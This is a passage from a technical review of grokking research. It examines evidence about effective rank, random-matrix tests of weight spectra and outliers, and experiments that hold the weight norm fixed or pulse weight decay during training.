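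The evidence for a delay is weaker than the evidence for failure. Onsets varied by several thousand steps between runs with the same setting, and the averages leave out the runs that failed. Oddly, embeddings capped at rank 24 did better than those capped at 32, which suggests that chance played a large part with only five runs at each cap. The results give little sign that low rank speeds up grokking, but they do not measure precisely how much low rank slows it down.

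Mehendale and Chopra also added a nuclear-norm penalty to the simpler network. At a strength of 10⁻⁷, it cut the effective rank from 116 to 79 before the onset and delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Penalties at least three times as strong prevented learning altogether.

### Keeping the rank from falling

In the opposite experiment, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to prevent the activity of a transformer's last layer before its output, rather than its weights, from concentrating in a few directions. They measured how evenly this activity spread over directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 during training, with a rapid drop about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

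Truong and colleagues then replaced each example's activity with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's. With this change, grokking occurred about 5,000 steps later on average (p = 0.044). They interpret this as evidence that concentration drives generalization.

The mixing may instead have delayed grokking by giving the output layer misleading information about every example. If the other example is chosen independently, mixing shrinks the variation along every direction by the same 18%, so it does not spread the activity more evenly. Truong and colleagues also report that mixing kept their measure above its usual threshold, yet all ten networks still grokked. In networks without attention, the measure fell but the networks never generalized.

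### Reconciling the penalties and the caps

Differences in what the experiments compared explain much of the apparent conflict between the claim that a low-rank penalty induces grokking and the finding that low rank does not speed it up. DeMoss and colleagues always combined their penalty with weight decay and noise. Notsawo and colleagues used a nuclear-norm penalty alone, in place of weight decay, so it supplied regularization that the network otherwise lacked. The transformers of Mehendale and Chopra already had strong weight decay, and their simpler network grokked without any, so neither needed more regularization.

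A penalty puts pressure on every direction throughout training, but the loss gradient can preserve any useful direction or rebuild it later. Li describes this as soft selection. A cap removes directions before the network has learned which ones are useful and puts no pressure on those that remain, so capping a matrix at 32 directions does not push it down to 13.

The results with caps are therefore evidence that having fewer directions is not enough to make a network generalize sooner. A weak penalty that favors low rank could still help a network leave a memorizing solution, and its timing may matter. In the theorem of Notsawo and colleagues, the penalty is weak enough for the network to fit its data first. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, the penalty that delayed grokking had already compressed the weights before grokking began. That network's solution also used nearly all its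 directions.

A more direct test would add the spectral-entropy penalty only after memorization, with no weight decay or noise. Until someone runs it, the transformer evidence favors the view that rank falls mostly because training removes the memorizing circuit. Pressure toward low rank may be one of several ways to remove it.

### Larger networks

Rank also falls in networks that do not grok. In work later included in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values of four larger networks during ordinary training: an image classifier, an image-generating diffusion model, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. Effective rank generally decreased in nearly all their weight matrices because the largest singular values grew much faster than the rest. The thesis also includes evidence from Pythia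 language models with up to 3 billion weights.

Yunis and colleagues then deleted half of the singular values in every matrix except the last. Networks that kept the larger values performed almost as well as the originals, without further training. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank further in all four networks. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance on new data, but very strong decay made the weights collapse.

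Because rank commonly falls during training, a fall alone cannot identify a change from memorization to generalization. A useful network also doesn't always need very low rank. Yunis and colleagues suggest that language models may have to memorize facts about rare words, which could require many directions.

Training networks on random labels allows a more direct comparison between memorizing and generalizing weights. As described earlier, the inner layers had lower rank with true labels than with random ones in a simple image network, a larger image classifier and a speech recognizer. The difference was clearest in the simple network, which fitted both sets of labels perfectly. The speech recognizer never fully fitted its random labels, so its weights are a less certain example of memorization.

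Yunis and colleagues also measured whether the strongest output directions of one layer matched the strongest input directions of the next. With true labels, the middle layers became aligned and stayed that way, while with random labels the alignment appeared early and then vanished. They suggest that true labels give the layers a shared structure to pass along, which random labels lack. But in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, alignment was no more reliable a sign of generalization than low rank. The directions that attention wrote to closely matched those that the hidden neurons read from, and the match was about as close in the networks that never grokked as in those that did.

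## Random-matrix tests and the later loss of generalization

Effective rank condenses a matrix's singular values into one number, whereas random-matrix tests compare their whole distribution with the one that random weights would produce. Prakash and Martin applied two such tests to networks they kept training long after grokking, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed high. After this late collapse, a network fits its training data but fails on much of the test data, as a memorizing network does on the plateau, so the two can be compared directly.

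### The spectrum of random weights

Let W be a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. The tests use the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Their average equals the mean squared weight.

If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², almost all the eigenvalues fall within a fixed range. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes their distribution over this range, which has the edges

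λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², where Q = N/M

The first layer of Prakash and Martin's MNIST network connects 784 pixels to 200 neurons, so Q is 3.92 and 1/√Q is 0.505. With a variance of 1, random entries would give eigenvalues between 0.495² ≈ 0.245 and 1.505² ≈ 2.27. The second layer is a 200-by-200 matrix, so its range is 0 to 4. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge by order M^(−2/3), or about 0.03 for M = 200. An eigenvalue well beyond that margin is an outlier, and random entries of ordinary size would almost never produce one.

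### The power-law exponent alpha

In trained networks, the eigenvalues often extend far beyond the upper edge. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, describe the density of these large eigenvalues by a power law:

ρ(λ) ~ λ^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ cuts the density to a sixteenth when α is 4, but only to a quarter when α is 2. WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin develops, starts the tail where the power law fits best, then estimates α by maximum likelihood. The estimate is very sensitive to that starting point.

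Martin and Hinrichs interpret an α above about 6 as a sign that a layer is undertrained, and values between 2 and 6 as typical of good layers. They regard 2 as ideal and anything lower as a sign of overfitting. These ranges come mainly from surveys of published networks. Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that performance peaks at an α of 2, but the theory in *SETOL* does not require this.

A power law has infinite variance for any exponent α up to 3, and its mean also becomes infinite at 2. They call 2 a critical value because the variance is infinite below it, but that is also true between 2 and 3. The mean eigenvalue equals the mean squared weight, so an α below 2 would imply that the weights of an infinitely large matrix have infinite variance. A layer with 200 eigenvalues always has a finite mean, so it need not change abruptly when α crosses 2.

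Other researchers question whether α measures anything well defined. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that the largest singular values did not follow a power law in most cases they examined. Martin and Hinrichs attribute one such negative result to not fitting the exponent and the start of the tail together. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed that a matrix's size and proportions bias estimates of α. This makes it risky to compare α between a 784-by-200 layer and a 200-by-200 one, or to apply the same cutoff to both, but it matters less for changes within a single layer.

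### Alpha from memorization to late collapse

In a 2025 study, Prakash and Martin measured α in the MNIST network described earlier. They had multiplied its initial weights by 8 to induce grokking, then trained it without weight decay for ten million steps, using each training image about two million times. Its test accuracy peaked near step one million and fell to about 50% by the end.

A 2026 follow-up added a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The values of α were as follows:

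| Weights | Memorization | Peak test accuracy | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

On MNIST, α fell throughout, so it distinguished the memorizing network from the collapsed one. But the first layer's α was not close to 2 when test accuracy was highest. Prakash and Martin suggest that with so few images, α takes a very long time to reach 2 in each layer, and other damage appears first. An α of 0.9 is also hard to interpret, because a power law with an exponent below 1 is not a valid distribution unless it has an upper cutoff.

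It is unclear whether a falling α gives any warning of the loss of test accuracy. The 2025 paper describes α falling below 2 before and during the loss, while the follow-up places the fall just after it.

In modular addition, the overall average α was almost exactly 2 at peak accuracy, as the theory predicts, but four of the eight matrices had averages below 2, which under the theory should indicate overfitting. After the collapse, none of the eight averages was below 2. The overall average was close to its value during memorization, so the memorizing and collapsed transformers look nearly the same by α alone.

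Prakash and Martin acknowledge that α is unreliable for this transformer. At peak accuracy, many of its layers had one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a well-formed tail. The sine and cosine method should produce this pattern, since each frequency takes up only two directions. A power law fitted to so few values is a poor measure of how well the network has learned.

Both studies also lack a control group of networks that memorize but never generalize. The fall in average α on MNIST between memorization and grokking, from 4.0 to 2.9, could therefore be an effect of training ten times longer.

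### The shuffling test

The second test looks for outliers that remain after a matrix's entries have been put in random order:

1. Take a weight matrix from a saved copy of the network.
2. Move its entries to random positions, keeping every value.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
4. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of them.
5. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge by more than the expected fluctuation.
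6. Repeat with new shuffles to check that the count is stable.

Shuffling removes large eigenvalues that depend on how the weights are arranged. Suppose all 784 rows of a matrix are the same list of 200 random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, about 200. After shuffling, the largest eigenvalue falls to about 2.27, the upper edge of the spectrum for random entries.

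Prakash and Martin use the term "correlation traps" for eigenvalue outliers that remain after a weight matrix's entries are shuffled. The name is misleading, because shuffling destroys any correlation between positions. Apart from random variation, the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues depend only on its shape and its histogram of weights. An outlier that remains therefore means that the histogram is unusual, typically because a few weights are very large or the mean is far from zero.

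Prakash and Martin prove that a large N × M matrix has an outlier if even one entry exceeds σ(√N + √M) in size, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. For the first MNIST layer, this threshold is about 42 standard deviations. That layer starts with a standard deviation of about 0.165, so at that spread an entry of size 7 would suffice.

### Outlier counts and extreme weights

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, collected the counts for these networks, including an MNIST network trained with a weight decay of 0.01:

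| Weights | Memorization | Peak test accuracy | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST without decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST with decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Another experiment trained an eight-layer transformer, similar to the language model GPT-2, on invented facts about 2,000 entities. To answer a question, the network had to combine two facts, such as who a person's employer was and which city that employer was in. The network memorized its training questions, learned to answer new ones, and later lost much of that ability. Outliers appeared at about the time its test loss began to rise from its minimum.

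The weight histograms show that outliers can come from extreme individual weights. In the collapsed MNIST network, the first layer contained the weight of −14.78 mentioned earlier and another of 5.67, the second layer contained one of −4.68, and the third contained one of 2.56. No weights were this extreme at peak accuracy. Rounding errors of the kind Barron and colleagues described are an unlikely cause, because Prakash and Martin used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic.

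Slow drift could produce such weights. A weight would reach −14.78 in ten million steps if it moved an average of only 0.0000015 per step, which is 0.3% of the learning rate. With a weight decay of 0.01, the same steady drift would stop at a size of about 0.3, where the decay balances the drift. This may be why the network with weight decay had fewer outliers. That network's test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and then levelled off, so a network can have outliers without a serious loss of generalization.

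The exact outlier counts are less certain than the contrast between phases. One table in the 2025 paper lists an outlier in each MNIST layer at peak accuracy, but the text and another table report none. The newest paper's main table has zeros, but a robustness check found an average of 2.3 outliers across three layers during grokking and 34 after the collapse. A few outliers may therefore appear while the network still generalizes well.

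The totals after the collapse also differ. In one collapsed MNIST network, Prakash and Martin counted about 38 outliers across the three layers. The last layer has only ten eigenvalues, so at least 28 of the outliers must be in the first two, compared with an average of 8.5 in the table above. The number of outliers evidently varies a great deal between runs or checkpoints.

### What the controls rule out

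Prakash and Martin then altered the collapsed network in several ways and shuffled each version 50 times:

| Change to the network | Average number of outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean weight | 36.4 |
| Alter the largest weights by the same total amount as removing the outliers would | 37.6 |
| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

In the last two rows, they changed as many weights in each layer as it had outliers.

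Subtracting the mean had little effect, so a shifted mean does not explain most of the outliers. This counts against the definition in *SETOL* and against the two earlier papers, which described the outliers as large shifts in the mean.

Prakash and Martin conclude from the last two rows that the outliers involve more than the largest weights. But setting those weights to zero, about 38 of the network's 198,800, removed 40% of the outliers. The eigenvalues of a shuffled matrix depend only on the values in it, so the remaining outliers must come from the remaining values. The most likely source is other large weights. An experiment could check this by setting progressively more of them to zero.

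### Removing the outliers

To test whether the outliers do any harm, Prakash and Martin removed them during further training. They recorded each shuffle, deleted the outlying direction from the shuffled matrix, and returned the entries to their original positions. All runs started from the same collapsed MNIST network, which had a test accuracy of 50.3%, and continued for 3,000 passes through the training images.

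| Continued training | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Outliers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 50.8% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Edit the largest weights | 58.9% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Remove the outliers | 64.5% | 100% | 2.2 |

Removing the outliers improved test accuracy by almost 14 percentage points compared with ordinary training, which is the best evidence that the outliers contribute to the collapse. Editing the largest weights achieved 60% of that gain, which suggests that extreme weights cause much of the damage. The recovery was only partial, since a similar network whose initial weights were multiplied by 4 instead of 8 averaged 89% test accuracy during its grokking phase.

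Individual outliers can be harmful, useful or irrelevant. Prakash and Martin illustrate this with a linear regression model that has c input dimensions for every training example. Along one direction that matters for the answer, the inputs have 1 + γ times the usual variance. In the limit of many examples, this extra variance increases the test error if γ is below c(c − 2) and reduces it if γ is above that. The direction stands out from the random bulk once γ exceeds √c. With c = 4, the direction is detectable when γ is above 2, but the extra variance is harmful until γ reaches 8 and helpful beyond that. The outlier here is in the data, so the model is only an analogy for outliers in weights.

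They also estimated each outlier's influence without test data, by feeding the network random inputs and measuring how much its output probabilities changed when they removed the outlier. The rank correlation between this score and the change in test error was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.90 on modular addition and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style network. The score measures only the size of an outlier's effect, so labelled examples are still needed to find out whether removing the outlier helps.

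### How the memorizing and collapsed networks differ

The outlier counts show that networks with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy can have very different weights. In these experiments, at least, a network can memorize its training examples without any extreme weights. The collapsed network is in a different state from the one it was in on the plateau.

Prakash and Martin's Fourier measurements of the modular addition transformer make the difference clearer. They examined three saved copies of the network, all with 100% training accuracy:

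| Copy | Test accuracy | Share of the embedding's Fourier energy in the three strongest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 13% | 28% |
| Peak test accuracy | 100% | 89% |
| Late collapse | 60% | 12% |

The same three frequencies were strongest in every copy. If all frequencies were equally strong, these three would together make up about 5% of the total. The generalizing circuit was therefore already partly visible during memorization, which agrees with the results of Nanda and colleagues.

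After the collapse, the embedding was spread over many frequencies, but the circuit remained. The average pattern of the logits still peaked at the correct answer, and its power at the strongest frequency was 48 times higher than at peak accuracy. Attention also still responded to the same numbers in both input positions, as addition requires, whereas in the memorizing network it responded to different numbers in each. These measurements suggest that the network kept computing the sum, but other contributions to the logits grew enough to overwhelm it on many test pairs. That description fits the measurements better than "catastrophic forgetting", Prakash and Martin's term for the collapse.

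Simpler statistics can also separate some of these states. In the MNIST network with the smaller initial weights, the weight norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 afterwards. The shuffling test has the advantage of not needing a separately chosen threshold for each network. Prakash and Martin report that kurtosis tracked the collapse in the GPT-2-style network but not in modular addition, where the outlier count tracked it.

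### Limits of the evidence

The late collapse has been studied in only three settings. The MNIST network grokked because it started with unusually large weights, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) regards as an artificial way to produce grokking outside algorithmic tasks. The most severe MNIST collapse happened without weight decay. The GPT-2-style network was trained with weight decay, but at its learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about 14% over the whole run. The collapse may therefore be rare under the stronger decay used in most grokking experiments.

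In the most careful statistical test, Prakash and Martin compared the first MNIST layer with 1,000 simulated random matrices and found a clear departure from the Marchenko–Pastur law only after the collapse. But the test covers less of training than its labels suggest. The pre-grokking checkpoint came from step 140, when the network was still learning its training images, and the grokking checkpoint came from step 66,667, well before test accuracy peaked. The modular addition transformer provides better evidence that memorization produces no outliers, because it had already fitted all its training data.

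Martin, who created WeightWatcher and helped develop the theory behind it, also has a stake in the results. The program is open source, so other researchers can repeat the measurements, and an independent replication would be valuable.

Prakash and Martin also applied both tests to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They found unusually many layers with α below 2, and many outliers after shuffling. In their earlier 2026 paper, they suggested that these anomalies might harm the models in unpredictable ways. In the later paper, they treat the outliers only as a reason to investigate particular layers, because nobody has yet removed the outliers and measured the effect.

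Outliers also occur in other widely used networks. Martin and Hinrichs show one in VGG16, a standard image classifier, and caution that not every outlier goes with poor generalization. The gpt-oss models also lack the training history available for the small networks, so the measurements cannot show whether either model once generalized better.

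## Experiments that alter weight norm or weight decay during training

Weight decay lowers the weight norm and also helps many networks generalize, so a falling norm and better generalization would occur together even if the norm had no effect on generalization. The norm could also fall because the network has found a general solution that needs a smaller norm. Measurements from ordinary training cannot distinguish these possibilities, even when a statistic such as the norm closely tracks test accuracy.

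Researchers can test the effect of an intervention by copying a partly trained network, changing one thing in one copy, and continuing to train both. The copies share their initial weights, training examples and history, so any later difference comes from the change. Changing only one thing is difficult, however, because scaling up the weights, for example, usually scales up the logits too. The rank caps described earlier were one such intervention. Others alter the weight norm or weight decay.

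### The norm at the onset of generalization

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* first measures networks trained without intervention. The experimenters trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on modular addition and recorded its weight norm at the onset of generalization, when test accuracy reached 90%. The paper calls this the critical norm. With p = 59, it was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table. In another set of runs, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the onset time sevenfold but the critical norm by less than 1%.

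The critical norm depends on the training setup. It fell from about 63 to 55 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 1 to 3. It grew with the modulus p, roughly as p^0.38, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

After memorization, the weight norm falls toward a level where shrinkage from weight decay balances growth from gradient updates. Networks that generalize while the norm is settling near that level would have similar norms at the onset of generalization, whatever made them generalize. Similar norms at the onset therefore suggest a threshold that the network must cross, but they could also arise without one.

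### Holding the norm fixed

The experimenters tested for a threshold by holding the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical norm. Starting after memorization but before generalization, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor after every training step. For example, if a step left the norm at 55.0 and the target was 54.6, the factor was 0.993. This rescaling preserved the weights' relative sizes and did not change Adam's running averages.

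The table gives the median number of steps to the onset for p = 59, with 16 networks at each setting.

| Held norm ÷ critical norm | Held norm | Onset, learning rate 0.001 | Onset, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so the critical norm is not a threshold, but the norm strongly affects when generalization begins. At the lower learning rate, raising the held norm by 53% delayed the onset about 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold made the onset 1.7 to 3.2 times earlier, which the paper summarizes as about twofold.

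At the lower learning rate, no network held at 1.30 times the critical norm generalized before step 20,000. If the experimenters had stopped there, they would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. A few networks had still not generalized at step 30,000, but when the experimenters repeated this setting with a limit of 160,000 steps, every network generalized.

### The delay law

The paper fits these results with an exponential:

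T ∝ e^(αρ)

Here T is the number of steps to the onset, ρ is the held norm divided by the critical norm, and α is a constant. A fit with one α shared across the moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71, and a separate starting level for each modulus, gave α ≈ 7.5 with R² = 0.996.

Compared with holding the norm at its critical value, holding it at ρ multiplies the onset time by e^(α(ρ − 1)). The law therefore implies the following delays:

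- **10% above the critical norm:** e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as long, or about 8,600 steps instead of 4,077.
- **20% above the critical norm:** e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as long, or about 18,300 steps.

The measurements roughly agree with the formula. At 15% above the critical norm, the formula gives a factor of 3.1 and the table gives 3.3. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) found that a norm 10% above critical moved the onset from 3,675 steps to 8,888, a factor of 2.4. At 30% above, the formula gives 9.5 but the table gives only 6.8, so the delay grows more slowly there than the formula predicts.

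This slowdown may come from rounding errors. Truong repeated two of the high-norm settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At 15% above the critical norm, the results barely changed. At 25% above, the 32-bit networks generalized at around step 25,000, while the 64-bit networks still had not generalized by step 60,000. In the 32-bit runs, the probability of the correct answer had rounded to exactly 1 for 31% of the training examples. Rounding errors evidently made the networks generalize earlier, so without them the delay might keep rising at least as steeply as the law predicts.

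The exponent also varies between networks. Separate fits gave 7.9 for p = 41 and 7.1 for p = 71, a difference that could be chance. But Truong's results for p = 97 correspond to an exponent of about 6.2, which suggests that the exponent falls slowly as the modulus grows. In a one-layer attention network, the exponent was about 15, and a norm 15% above the critical value delayed the onset from step 6,608 to step 73,966.

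That attention network had no layer normalization, a common operation that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. With layer normalization, the scale of most weights has little effect on the output. In runs that used it, the total norm at the onset varied, and only the norm of the output layer stayed consistent. Holding the norm of a single group of weights fixed changed the timing by at most a factor of two. The delay law therefore applies only where the weight norm controls the size of the network's outputs. This limits its relevance to large language models, nearly all of which use layer normalization.

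### Checks on the clamp

Rescaling the weights thousands of times might itself disturb training. To test this, Truong saved networks at step 800 and continued training copies of each from that point. Truong held one copy's weight norm at its step-800 value and another's 15% higher. Both copies were rescaled in the same way, but the one with the higher norm took 3.4 times as long to generalize for p = 59 and 3.3 times as long for p = 97.

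Rescaling the norm only once has much less effect on the onset of generalization. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, multiplying the norm once by a factor and then letting it change freely left the onset within about 15% of its usual time, because the norm soon returned to its normal course. Truong's exchange of norms between pairs of transformers, described earlier, was also a one-time change, and it moved the onset only about 30% of the way toward that of the network that supplied the norm.

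To test whether holding the norm below its critical value is equivalent to stronger regularization, the experimenters trained networks with weight decays between 1 and 8 without constraining the norm. Stronger decay produced the same combinations of low norm and early onset of generalization. They argue that the delays above the critical norm are different, because no setting of weight decay leads to norms between 63 and 71. But in their own results, networks with a decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, so weaker decay can reach at least the bottom of that range.

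Truong is the first author of both the original study and the follow-up, so evidence from another researcher is useful. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* reports that a transformer whose norm was held low during training generalized a median of 8.6 times sooner than usual, with larger speedups at lower norms.

### Partial failure on sparse parity

The experimenters repeated the study on sparse parity, using a network without layer normalization. As in modular addition, the weight norm at the onset depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate. Across a fourfold range of learning rates, the onset time varied about fourfold but the norm varied by only 3%.

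Two other results did not carry over. The norm at the onset changed with the amount of training data, whereas in modular addition it had stayed almost constant. Holding the norm high delayed generalization only as much as weaker weight decay that led to the same norm. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the norm has an effect on this task beyond that of ordinary regularization.

The paper suggests that sparse parity has many generalizing solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one. This is untested. The contrast between the tasks may also be smaller than it appears, because the modular addition comparison did not include weak weight decay values such as 0.3.

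### How a high norm delays generalization

Larger weights produce larger logits, so the delay could come from the logits rather than the norm itself. Truong separated the two by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. This can shrink the logits without changing the norm.

For p = 59, holding the norm 15% above its critical value delayed the onset of generalization from step 3,675 to step 12,600. At the same high norm, raising the temperature to 1.3 moved the onset back to step 6,825, and raising it to 1.7 moved it to step 3,450. Memorization took 175–200 steps throughout. A temperature that returned the logits to their usual size removed 83% of the delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97.

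Cross-entropy loss may explain the effect. The gradient from a training example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong answers. If the correct logit exceeds a single incorrect logit by 20, that probability is about 2 in a billion. A temperature of 1.7 reduces the gap to 11.8, which makes the gradient more than 2,000 times larger. Adam compensates for small gradients, but only while they are well above its constant ε, so the size of the effect may depend on ε.

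With squared-error loss, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, a norm 15% above the critical value still delayed the onset by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The norm must therefore also affect the onset in some way other than through output size. Shifting some of the norm between the embedding and the output layer, with the total fixed, also changed the onset time by a factor of up to 2.2.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* adds a training term that pulls together the network's internal representations of examples with the same answer. With this term, 22 of 30 networks generalized at norms where ordinary training failed. Their average confidence stayed around 0.6 to 0.7, compared with more than 0.99 in ordinary training at the same norms. This supports the explanation based on logits, but lower confidence is not enough by itself. When the term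 grouped examples at random, confidence also stayed low, and none of 20 networks generalized.

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) held the weight norm at values from 35 to 70, with and without such a term, and found that the term changed the exponent of the delay law. The exponent is therefore specific to the training setup rather than a general property of the weight norm.

The competing explanation, that large weights make each update proportionally smaller, has some support. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, transformers generalized quickly when their weights were periodically returned to a constant norm. But the change in relative update size is too small to explain the delay law. Going from the lowest to the highest norm in the table makes each update about 35% smaller relative to the weights. An eightfold increase in the learning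 rate, which changes relative update size far more, shifted the onset by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed weight decay at many points on the plateau. The tasks were sparse parity, addition modulo 67, and parity matching, which is deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both odd or both even. They saved the complete training state of each of 70 baseline runs every 25 epochs. From each saved state, they trained ten branches for 500 epochs with weight decay raised or lowered by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, for a total of 239,260 branches. They then restored the usual decay and waited for each branch to generalize.

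The pulses were weak. The parity-matching networks had a weight decay of 5, and the strongest pulse changed it by only 0.25, or 5%. At their learning rate of 0.001, raising the decay by that much for 500 epochs makes a weight with no gradient about 12% smaller than it would otherwise be.

Early in the plateau, weight decay pulses moved the onset of generalization earlier or later with no consistent relation to their direction or strength. Later, increases in decay brought generalization forward and decreases delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. In one parity-matching run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. In that run, the effects became consistent between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. All three tasks showed the same general pattern.

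However, the parity-matching runs were unusual. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, of which 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end. Only 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise in accuracy, and the study used the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 networks met similar criteria. The modular addition results are more representative because Lin and Wang used all 16 networks. These results were also particularly consistent.

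They also tried pulses in a network trained with an L1 penalty instead of weight decay. Stronger penalties led to earlier generalization while test accuracy was still low, but the effect was clearly ordered by penalty strength only shortly before generalization began.

### Barriers between generalizing solutions

A pulse could change when a network generalizes, which solution it reaches, or both. To tell these apart, Lin and Wang compared the weights of each branch and its baseline when each first reached 95% test accuracy. They measured the test loss at 51 evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds the linear interpolation between the two end losses. If the end losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the loss halfway is 1.1, the excess there is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.

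Early pulses in weight decay often led to solutions separated from the baseline by a high barrier. The barriers fell toward zero as the pulses came later, so a small change in weight decay late in the plateau no longer led the network to a separate solution. The later pulses still made the network generalize earlier or later, in order of their strength.

In parity matching, the barriers dropped at about the time the effects of the pulses became ordered, but in modular addition the barriers were already low well before that. A network can therefore be committed to one connected group of solutions while its response to weight decay is still irregular.

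Later pulses also leave a branch less time to move away from its baseline, which could by itself lower the barriers. Lin and Wang therefore compared pulses that started only 500 epochs apart and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. The weights moved in clearly different directions from the baseline after the earlier pulses, but stayed on much the same path after the later ones. This suggests that lack of time is not the main reason for the lower barriers, although the comparison covers three runs and uses a two-dimensional projection of the weights.

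Truong found a similar pattern in exchange experiments, which gradually turned one transformer's weights toward the direction of another's. Networks with a low norm kept their own final frequencies for longer than networks with a high norm. In modular addition, they switched to the other network's frequencies only after 64–89% of the turn, compared with 24–30% for high-norm networks. The low-norm networks were also closer to generalizing, and the experiments did not separate the effects of these two differences.

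### Weight decay when the norm stays constant

In the parity-matching runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for most of the plateau and began a sustained fall only when test loss started to improve. Yet small changes in weight decay already controlled the timing thousands of epochs before that fall. Changes in the norm were also almost uncorrelated with the emergence of the ordered response (median correlation −0.03 across 30 runs). These results seem to conflict with the finding that the norm sets the timing.

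Weight decay can still be acting when the norm is constant. At the settings used here, a weight with no gradient would halve in about 140 epochs. Lin and Wang attribute the constant norm to updates from the loss that replace what decay removes.

The total weight norm can also stay the same while weight moves from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one. Merrill and colleagues saw such a shift in sparse parity, where the weights of a few neurons grew while those of the rest shrank.

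However, Lin and Wang found little sign of such an exchange in parity matching. The restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The parity pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed close to zero until about the time the network generalized. The networks' response to weight decay changed much earlier, but Lin and Wang did not identify what in the networks caused this.

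AdamW's decay shrinks every weight by the same factor, so a pulse first makes the branch's norm slightly different from the baseline's. Further changes come from how gradient updates respond to this difference. Lin and Wang's comparison with the norm uses only the baseline runs, so it shows that the baseline norm need not fall for decay to affect the timing, but differences in norm between branches could still matter. If the delay law for modular addition applied here, holding the norm even 4% higher would delay the onset by about 35%.

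When experimenters hold the weight norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every step, they undo the shrinkage from weight decay and leave only a tiny change in relative update size. But the rescaling also shrinks every weight whenever a gradient update would increase the norm, so it takes over the role of decay. Weights that the gradient does not maintain can still fade, even though the total norm stays constant.

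Weight decay can also affect the direction of the weights once gradient updates respond to it. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) either froze the norm of a transformer's weights at the memorization step or removed weight decay from then on. None of the six altered networks generalized within the training limit, while all three unaltered ones did. The altered networks' weights turned 10–13 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47 degrees by the onset of generalization in ordinary runs. Both interventions kept the norm high and limited the turning, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

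These failures are consistent with the earlier finding that a high norm only delays generalization, because the networks may have needed more time. In ordinary runs, the norm fell from about 109 at memorization to about 48 at the onset of generalization. Freezing the norm at memorization therefore held it at about 2.3 times its usual onset value, far beyond the range that the delay law covers.

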